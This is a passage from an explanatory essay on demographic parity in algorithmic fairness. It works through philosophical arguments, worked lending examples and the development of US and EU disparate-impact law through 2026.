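| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The selection rates are 60% and 50%, so the rule violates demographic parity. But it ignores the rooms and uses only the number that matters, and no other rule could be expected to do better. Hedden concludes that the rule doesn't treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. The base rates are equal here, so the violation doesn't depend on the gap that makes a perfect predictor violate demographic parity. The rule also violates every other criterion on Hedden's list of eleven except calibration within groups.

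The argument does not depend on coins. Hedden also imagines predicting something like loan default from features that people acquired through an unjust process, and then assigning those people to rooms at random. Nobody suffers that injustice because of their room.

Critics reply that rooms are too unlike races or sexes. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) point out that a rule may be fair when it violates a criterion between arbitrary groups but unfair when it violates the same criterion between socially salient ones. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people deal with each other in many areas of life. The paper defends equalized odds, but the reply works equally well for demographic parity.

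Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that fairness may require something of predictions about people that it doesn't require of predictions about coins. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a lender's score for an applicant comes from data about other, similar people, which they consider a moral difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also reports Lazar and Stone's reply that some reasons to care how a model treats a group depend on that group's history and wouldn't apply in every possible world.

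Hedden argues that fairness doesn't always require demographic parity, using an example in which people are assigned to rooms and an algorithm predicts their coin flips. He concedes that rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence what people are like, but says he needs only one case. He is right that one case is enough to refute the universal claim. Someone who thinks fairness requires parity between races in lending can accept everything about the example, but then has to explain why a history of injustice calls for equal selection rates and not some other remedy.

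Hedden would often address an unjust gap between groups without changing the prediction. He draws an analogy to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but is hard on poor drivers. A city could exempt those drivers, but he thinks it better to keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a society could keep an accurate prediction and respond to the gap with reparations or tax reform. However, a lender can't reform the tax system, and a government that could may not do so. Hedden also says that the best response may be to use different thresholds for different groups. He is judging predictions, not the decisions people base on them, so his argument is compatible with a lender keeping its calibrated scores and approving applicants from each group at equal rates.

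Some philosophers go further and say that fairness forbids parity when base rates differ. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, discuss a criterion that Eva had proposed earlier, base rate tracking:

average score in A − base rate in A = average score in B − base rate in B

On one view, groups should be treated differently only to the extent that they differ in the relevant respect, so with base rates of 60% and 30%, their average scores have to be 30 points apart. Eva finds it intuitively unfair to give two groups the same risk rating when one poses a greater risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives airport security as a counterexample. Everyone's bags go through the scanner, although passengers are not equally likely to carry something forbidden, and many people think this is fairer than searching only the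 passengers who seem risky. The practice satisfies demographic parity, with a selection rate of 100% in every group, and the burden on each passenger is small.

### Gaps that arise from injustice

In *Group Fairness: Independence Revisited*, Räz (2021) re-examined the objections raised by Dwork et al. and Hardt et al. and judged the case against demographic parity to be weak. Several of the objections describe a lender that satisfies parity but chooses borrowers badly within a group. These examples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but it may still be necessary.

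One argument for demographic parity starts from equality. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, trace demographic parity to "collectivist egalitarianism" and note two standard objections to it, that it ignores merit and that it reduces efficiency. Foulds and Pan reply that predicting an outcome and allocating a good are different tasks. Only prediction has to aim at accuracy. If poverty and racism helped produce the differences in applicants' predicted grades, a college may have reasons not to admit people in order of those grades, even when the predictions are correct.

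In a speech, President Lyndon Johnson described a hundred-yard race between two runners, one of them with shackled legs. When the judges stop the race, the shackled runner has covered ten yards and the other fifty. If they only remove the shackles and let the race continue, he stays forty yards behind for no good reason. The example supports some kind of compensation, but a race has no purpose beyond ranking the runners. A loan has to be repaid, and raising an applicant's ranking to make up for past disadvantage doesn't give her the income to repay it.

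Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, try to state exactly when injustice calls for parity. The usual discussion of worldviews compares people's abilities with the measurements of them. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, and use the term "life's bias" for whatever causes groups with equal potential to develop it unequally. Suppose two groups are born with the same average potential to become good salespeople, but one has less money, so its members more often take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. By the time they apply for sales jobs, they are less qualified on average, and their CVs reflect this accurately.

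When measurements are accurate, a plausible rule is to enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and unjust circumstances caused the gap in their base rates. People aren't responsible for the circumstances they grow up in, so they shouldn't lose opportunities because of them.

Even this rule requires a theory of justice, because not every influence on a person's abilities is unjust. Some philosophers think parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the stories give those children an advantage. On this view, if reading to children is more common in one culture than in another, the resulting gap would not need to be corrected. A luck egalitarian, who objects to all inequalities that people are not responsible for, would disagree.

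Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule, using two counterexamples.

In one hypothetical case, every fetus would normally have the same risk of a severe congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced many mothers in the green group to live near polluting factories, so their children have the disorder more often. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies exactly which fetuses need it. A rule that requires demographic parity when a gap is unjust and the groups have equal potential would require equal treatment rates here. But any departure from the test's results would either withhold the cure from a child who needs it or give migraines to a child who doesn't. This would benefit nobody, and at least one person could reasonably complain.

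The other example concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. The orange group mostly lives in a dense city and the green group in thinly populated suburbs, because each has a mild and innocent preference for living among its own members. A drone sent to the city is much more likely to save someone. If the programmers only maximise the number of lives saved, an orange person might be ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person. No injustice caused this difference, yet Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires an equal chance of rescue for both groups, since everyone needs saving equally and nobody deserves to drown because they live in a suburb.

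Hertweck and colleagues admit that the flood case is less conclusive. To see why, suppose 1,100 people are stranded in each area, and there are 110 drone flights, each of which can save ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every flight to the city saves 1,100 people. To give both groups equal prospects, the rescuers have to send 100 flights to the suburbs and 10 to the city. That saves 100 people in each area, or 200 in total, which is 900 fewer than if every flight went to the city. They accept that a good policy would compromise between saving the most people and giving both groups equal prospects, so the case shows at most that equal prospects have some moral weight.

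The medical case matters more for lending because it depends on a treatment that harms people who don't need it. Hertweck and colleagues note that other supposed benefits can also harm recipients, such as admission to a university that is too demanding for the student. A loan may similarly harm a borrower who will default.

### What justifies an unequal outcome?

Loi and colleagues propose a principle that can explain these differing judgements. Every theory of justice names something that justifies giving one person more than another, such as need, effort or contribution. They call this the justifier, J. U is the benefit or harm a person receives, and G is the person's socially salient group. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires that for every value j of the justifier,

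E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

where E is the expected value. People who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes must have equal prospects, whichever group they belong to. The principle allows bad luck. If innocent defendants born on odd dates are convicted more often than those born on even dates, the outcomes are unjust, but the procedure can still be fair because birth dates are not socially salient. If innocent black men are convicted more often than innocent white men, the procedure is unfair.

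Different choices of J and U produce different criteria:

| What justifies unequal outcomes | What benefits or harms people | Resulting criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because all have an equal claim | The decision | Demographic parity | A lottery for places on a citizens' assembly |
| A legitimate qualification | The decision | Conditional statistical parity | Hiring among people with the same training |
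| The true outcome | The decision | Equalized odds | Cash to keep children in school |
| The decision | The true outcome | Sufficiency | Advice on whether to drive a racing car |

Loi and colleagues derive the last two rows, and the first two follow by the same substitution. In the school example, a city wants to give cash to exactly the children who would otherwise leave school early. Leaving early is the justifier and the cash is the benefit. Children who would leave must therefore have the same chance of getting the cash whatever their racial group, and the same condition applies separately to children who would stay.

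In the racing example, a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and warns some of them not to. Loi and colleagues suppose that people who ignore a warning have a weaker claim to survive than people who were told it was safe to drive. The recommendation is then the justifier and survival is the benefit, so people who get the same recommendation must have the same chance of surviving, regardless of their group. Loi and colleagues admit that the moral theory behind the example is unusual.

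The principle also shows how equal potential can lead to demographic parity. A group's selection rate is the average of its selection rates at each value of J, weighted by how common each value is in the group. If the principle holds, both groups have the same rate at each value. If J also has the same distribution in both groups, the weights are the same too, so the overall selection rates are equal.

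Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in each group would repay a loan if employers had always paid both groups fairly, but only 300 in group B actually would because their wages are unfairly low. If actual repayment justifies treating applicants differently, a perfect predictor of repayment is fair. But if the justification is whether a person would have repaid under fair wages, the lender must treat those 600 people the same way in both groups, and likewise the other 400, which makes the selection rates equal. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee that this principle is met, since a lender could also equalize the rates by choosing people in group B at random.

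This defence of parity is better than a bare appeal to equality because it identifies who has been wronged. But it is weaker when the good is a loan. The 300 people whom low wages have made unable to repay may have a strong claim to a benefit, but a loan they can't repay may not be one. If it isn't, approval is not the same as U, and equal approval rates don't give the groups equal prospects of benefiting. The argument is much stronger for a grant or a training place, which can help someone who has been held back without leaving them in debt.

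People who disagree about parity may also disagree about the justifier, so the principle may not resolve their dispute. Loi and colleagues accept that it has to be combined with an account of just outcomes. But it makes the disagreement easier to discuss, because a bank defending its accurate predictor and a critic demanding parity must each explain why repayment should or shouldn't decide who gets a loan.

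### Goods that do not depend on merit or need

Demographic parity is hardest to defend when merit or need should decide who gets something. A surgeon's licence should go to people who can operate safely, and a scarce medicine to people who are ill. Parity is easier to defend when, as Makhlouf and colleagues put it, one decision is preferable for everybody and no other consideration is relevant.

Exposure to job advertisements comes close to being a case where demographic parity is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Lambrecht and Tucker on an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be neutral between the sexes but was seen by more men than women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that other advertisers outbid this one to reach women. This could happen without anyone intending it, but women still heard less about a valuable opportunity,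 which the legal scholar Pauline Kim considers unfair.

Accuracy here means showing a job advertisement to people who will click on it. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women would click, and the advertiser can pay for 1,000 views. Showing it only to men produces 20 clicks, and dividing the views equally produces 15. With the equal division, the advertiser loses five clicks and the women who aren't interested lose a second or two, but 500 women learn about the jobs.

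The difference in interest may also result from earlier advertising. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, mention that companies in the 1980s aimed computer advertisements at men, which arguably contributed to today's gender gap in computing. An advertiser that follows the current gap in interest, even an accurately measured one, helps preserve it. Equal exposure has a limited effect, though. Dwork and colleagues observe that clicks may correlate strongly with group membership even when exposure is equal, so an advertiser can still learn who belongs to which group.

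Public representation is another case in which predictive accuracy matters little. A citizens' assembly is supposed to resemble the public, so organisers who draw names by lottery give each group the same expected selection rate. They have no reason to prefer people who are predicted to speak well. Search results also represent groups to the public. When Sweeney searched for people's names, a result about an arrest record was 25% more likely to appear if the first name sounded black than if it sounded white. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars consider results that repeat a demeaning stereotype unfair even if they reflect a real difference between groups. If those scholars are right, accuracy doesn't justify such results, although equal rates may not be the best remedy.

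### Levelling down

A lender can satisfy demographic parity by treating one group worse without treating the other any better. When the lender with a perfect predictor approves 30% of both groups, it refuses 300 people in group A who would have repaid and makes no additional loans to group B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It applies to any view on which equality is valuable in itself, since people can become equal by all becoming worse off.

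Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It*, discuss two alternatives to equality. Under maximin, a decision-maker should make the worst-off as well off as possible. Under sufficientarianism, everyone should have enough. They illustrate sufficientarianism with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive but only forty are available. If everyone received four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight.

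If a loan benefits whoever gets it, then under maximin the lender should raise group B's approval rate but has no reason to lower group A's just to match it. Some egalitarians, including G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, hold that justice requires equality even when it helps nobody, but they accept that other values can outweigh it. Equality seems clearly outweighed here, because lowering group A's rate would leave 300 people worse off and nobody better off.

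The levelling-down objection is weaker when the number of places is fixed. A college with 900 places can't refuse someone in group A without admitting someone else. If it admits 450 people from each group instead of 600 from group A and 300 from group B, 150 people lose a place and 150 gain one. This redistributes places rather than levelling down, though the redistribution still needs its own justification.

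Lenders can usually change how many loans they make. If required to approve both groups at the same rate, a commercial lender with a perfect predictor would choose 30%, because refusals cost it less than defaults. A regulator that wants to help group B therefore has to do more than require equal rates. It could also forbid the lender to lower either group's rate. The lender would then have to approve 60% of both groups and make 300 loans to people who default. This avoids levelling down, but it helps group B only if those loans benefit its members.

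### Effects on later credit scores

Whether they do is partly a question about the future. Liu and colleagues study it in a model with one round of decisions. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change for a borrower is

p × gain from repaying − (1 − p) × loss from defaulting

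Suppose the gain and the loss are both 50 points in the example with four score bands. On average, borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying gain 40 points, those with a 60% chance gain 10, those with a 40% chance lose 10, and those with a 10% chance lose 40. As the lender approves more of group B, starting with the best applicants, the group's average score first rises and then falls. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve.

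Now take the earlier case in which a repaid loan earns the lender $180 and a default costs it $820. Without parity, it approves only people who score 0.9. Under parity, its most profitable common rate depends on how large group B is:

| Group B's share of applicants | Common selection rate | Average change in score, group A | Average change in score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, without parity | None (52.5% and 15%) | +21 | +6 |
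| 50% | 15% | +6 | +6 |
| 20% | 25% | +10 | +7 |
| 15% | 35% | +14 | +6 |
| 5% | 52.5% | +21 | −1 |

When group B is half the pool, parity makes group A worse off without helping group B. When group B is a fifth of the pool, parity helps it slightly. When group B is only a twentieth, the lender's cheapest option is to keep lending to group A as before and lend to many people in group B who will probably default, so group B's average score falls.

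Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to profit the lender than to benefit the borrower, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score. Demographic parity can raise or lower that score, and lowers it when the disadvantaged group is small enough and would lose by being approved at the other group's rate. Equal opportunity can cause the same harm. It sometimes avoids harm where parity doesn't, but it can also lead lenders to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than they would without any constraint.

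A narrower gap also doesn't prove that anyone has gained. In this example, the gap between the groups' average scores grows by 15 points without parity. If the groups are the same size, parity stops the gap from growing, but only because group A gains less.

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most within a set limit on lost profit. In this example, the lender would approve the people in group B who score 0.6 as well as those who score 0.9. It would lose an average of $220 on each extra loan, group B would gain the full 7 points, and nobody in group A would lose a loan. If the lender can predict how loans affect people, this policy is at least as good as parity for each group, and better for at least one, at every group size in the table. However, the model omits any harm from refusal and covers only one round of lending, and Liu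 and colleagues expect wider economic changes to matter more over longer periods.

### Incentives to qualify

Decisions can also change the base rate by changing what people choose to do. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model workers who decide whether to acquire a skill and an employer who sees only an imperfect test of it. The two groups are alike at the start. A worker's gain from qualifying is

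value of the job × (chance of selection if qualified − chance of selection if unqualified)

The second factor is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Workers therefore have little reason to qualify if the employer selects hardly anyone or nearly everyone.

An invented example shows how this can produce a lasting gap. The better job is worth $10,000, and workers differ in how much it costs them to qualify. In both groups, 20% will qualify for a gain of $4,250 and 60% will for a gain of $6,000. The employer applies a moderate standard to group A, so 60% of that group qualifies and the employer selects 56%. It could apply any of three standards to group B:

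| Standard for group B | Qualified workers selected | Unqualified workers selected | Gain from qualifying | Share who qualify | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45% | 2.5% | $4,250 | 20% | 11% |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | $6,000 | 60% | 56% |
| Lax | 90% | 47.5% | $4,250 | 20% | 56% |

If an employer believes that few people in group B are qualified, it sets a strict standard for them. Few of them then bother to qualify, which confirms the belief. The base-rate gap is real, and an accurate employer would measure it, but the employer's own expectations sustain it.

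Demographic parity rules out the strict standard and allows the other two. Under the moderate standard, the gap disappears and the employer no longer needs a rule to treat the groups equally. Under the lax standard, workers in group B get the job so easily that most don't become qualified. The employer still thinks poorly of them and has to keep the standard low to meet the rule, which Coate and Loury call a patronising equilibrium. Parity can have opposite effects on the same population, depending on how the employer reaches the required rate.

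With a perfect predictor, parity can only weaken these incentives. Without parity, becoming creditworthy raises a person's chance of a loan from zero to 100%. With a common approval rate of 60%, future defaulters in group B have a 42.9% chance of a loan, so becoming creditworthy raises their chance by only 57 percentage points.

### Models in which both groups gain

In later models, a period of parity leads to a better result under certain conditions. Hu and Chen (2018), as summarised by Liu and colleagues, impose demographic parity only in a temporary labour market, where workers start out. This provably leads to an equitable long-run equilibrium in the permanent market, where parity is not required. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, simulate repeated lending with the TransUnion credit scores. In their simulation, parity harms the advantaged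 group for a time, but both groups end up better off. They caution that whether a fair policy is also best for the lender depends on the task and the starting conditions.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer policy becomes better for the lender too, once the policy's decisions have changed the applicants. Suppose a lender expects to break even on an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying. If she repays, her score improves, her chance of repaying a second loan is 88%, and the lender expects to earn $60 on that loan. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected later profit of 0.82 × $60, or about $49, which a comparison of policies on past data would miss.

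Lending to people just below the break-even point can pay for itself in this way. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when it does, some fairer policy is better for the lender than giving fairness little or no weight, and at least as good for the disadvantaged group. The result is simplest for a maximin version of fairness, which never reduces any group's approval rate. Demographic parity can reduce the advantaged group's rate, so the result also requires that the lender gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged one, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other.

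The theorem supports moving some way towards equal rates, but not necessarily to full parity. The loans that recover their cost are those to applicants near the break-even point, and reaching full parity may require lending to people far below it. A lender that planned ahead would also approve the applicants near break-even out of self-interest, so in this model a fairness rule partly makes up for the lender's short-sightedness.

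If the lender measures success by accuracy instead of profit, it can benefit from defaults, because a borrower whose score has collapsed is easier to classify next time. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that better results for the lender after a fairness rule takes effect do not show that the people it approved are better off.

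## How does discrimination law treat unequal selection rates?

American law does not require demographic parity. Unequal selection rates can start a discrimination case, but an employer can still win by justifying the practice that caused them. Lawyers call this a disparate impact claim, because a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others, whatever its author intended. The other main kind, disparate treatment, concerns intentional discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because of her race.

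### The three steps of a case

The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants more often, and neither had much to do with job performance. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

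In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, argues for a narrow reading of the law but sets out its three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
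2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Demographic parity treats a gap in selection rates as a violation, regardless of justification. Title VII states that it does not require employers to prefer any group because of a statistical imbalance.

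Even at the first step of a disparate impact claim, plaintiffs must show more than a gap in selection rates. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the hiring practice responsible, reasoning that employers who could lose on raw statistics would turn to quotas. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

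Equal selection rates don't guarantee that an employer will win a discrimination case. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the state had promoted 23% of black candidates and 14% of white candidates, but a written test at the start had eliminated a larger share of the black candidates. The Supreme Court allowed those who failed the test to sue over it.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. As a rule of thumb, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

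The Guidelines cover employment rather than credit, but the imaginary lender shows how the rule works. With a perfect predictor, it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.5, so it fails the 0.8 threshold. As in the earlier calculation, reaching 0.8 takes at least 180 wrong approvals, which raise group B's rate to 48%. The lender with four score bands also fails, with a ratio of 0.4. It can reach 0.8 with the smallest loss of accuracy by refusing the 100 people in group A who score 0.6 and approving 170 more in group B, 100 who score 0.4 and 70 who score 0.1.

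| | Perfect predictor | Four score bands |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors without a constraint | 0 | 320 |
| Errors at a ratio of 0.8 | 180 | 416 |
| Errors at demographic parity | 300 | 500 |

Meeting the four-fifths rule therefore adds a little more than half as many errors as full parity does. A perfect predictor fails the rule whenever the lower base rate is less than four-fifths of the higher one, as with base rates of 47% and 60%.

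The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If an employer hires six of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.5, but picking nine of the twenty at random would produce a gap at least that large 37% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is an acceptable 0.84, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

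The rule also compares only selection rates, not rejection rates. An employer that accepts 98% of one group and 92% of another has a ratio of 0.94, but it rejects the second group four times as often.

### Why an accurate predictor needs the second step

If the law stopped at the first step, an employer with a perfect test of who would do a job well could lose because the base rates differed, and could protect itself only by making errors. The second step gives the employer a defence, since it could hardly have better evidence that the test is job-related. The third step wouldn't help the claimant much, because any rule with a smaller gap in selection rates would make some errors and so would be less effective, at least if effectiveness means accuracy.

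The third step matters more with an imperfect predictor. One of the earlier lenders had good data only about group A. Both groups had a base rate of 40%, but it approved 37.5% of group A and nobody in group B. If it could cheaply obtain equally good data about group B, it would approve 37.5% of both groups, and its expected errors would fall from 500 to 200. A claimant who pointed to the better data would have a strong case against an employer in this position. The three steps can thus separate a gap caused by poor information from one caused by different base rates.

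The legal steps work less well when performance records are biased. The Guidelines let an employer defend a test by showing that its scores predict important parts of job performance. If the employer measures performance by a prejudiced supervisor's ratings, a test can pass by predicting the prejudice. The steps also don't depend on why base rates differ, so moral arguments for parity that rest on past injustice have little place in them.

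### Separate thresholds and intentional discrimination

Using a separate threshold for each group to reach demographic parity treats people differently because of their group, which is the basis of a disparate treatment claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

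An employer can also face legal trouble without using separate thresholds. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, well below four-fifths. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, holding that an employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exam was not job-related or if the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

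The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, a program that uses race during training to narrow a gap in selection rates could be unlawful, even if it isn't given applicants' race when it evaluates them.

### The federal retreat since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. The order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases that rely on the theory, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect on a rule depends on whether Congress or an agency wrote it.

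Agencies wrote disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. A 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private individuals from suing under those rules, so enforcement depended on the agencies. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in a final rule published on June 11, 2026, and the Department of Education (2026) followed on July 24.

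The Department of Health and Human Services issued its own rule that day, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports. The Education and Health rules took effect immediately, without public comment. In *Department of Education Ends Disparate Impact Enforcement Under Title VI* (2026), Mitropoulos and Hildonen expect a legal challenge to the Education rule. While that rule stands, the Education Department's civil rights office will pursue only intentional discrimination.

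The change matters most for school discipline, because schools suspend and expel black students more often. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) quotes the department's claim that schools can now deal with classroom problems without fear of federal enforcement. It also reports that 60 civil rights and education groups replied in a letter that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts have recognised the standard for decades.

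Title VII is harder to change because Congress wrote the three steps into the statute. In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of those steps is unconstitutional. The office would instead presume that selection procedures are job-related and hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. A claimant would also have to prove that an alternative works equally well, taking its cost into account.

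The EEOC plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, a government agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the EEOC does not appear to have issued the rule by early December. The withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the Guidelines, but the Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to them from its regulations (OPM, 2026).

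The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main discrimination statute for lenders. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). Fair housing groups sued the bureau over its changes in May. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. The imaginary lender would therefore be more exposed to such a claim over a home loan than over a car loan.

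### Does disparate impact push firms to decide by race?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced on August 7, 2026 that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims under any statute. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC argues that the only reliable way for firms to avoid liability is to balance their outcomes by race and every other protected characteristic. It says the business-necessity defence often provides little protection in practice, and it lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies".

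This argument has some force when base rates differ, because an accurate predictor can then fail the four-fifths rule. An employer that doubts it could prove job-relatedness may find it cheaper to equalise selection rates than to defend a lawsuit. But the pressure to do so depends on how hard job-relatedness is to prove. If courts readily accept evidence that a test is accurate, an employer with such evidence has little reason to balance its hiring by race.

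On July 1, 2026, a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they say the opinion provides no evidence that the law pressures employers to make decisions based on race. They also point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that is not limited to intentional discrimination. They think the opinion relies too heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in Ricci, which no other justice joined.

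The former officials also warn that employers could adopt screening tools, including AI, without checking them against the requirements of the job. This is a serious problem with presuming that selection procedures are job-related, because a test may have a plausible connection to the job and still be a poor predictor that rejects many capable people in one group. Under the opinion's standard, those people could win only by proving that a better test was available and cost no more.

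The opinion does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established three-step framework, because private claimants can still sue under Title VII and states can enforce their own discrimination laws.

### European law

European Union law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive sets no numerical threshold like four-fifths. It applies to services offered to the public as well as to jobs, so a lender may have to justify using an accurate score that results in a lower approval rate for one ethnic group. Accuracy is a weaker defence when the rule uses group membership directly. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck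 down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics about their risks.
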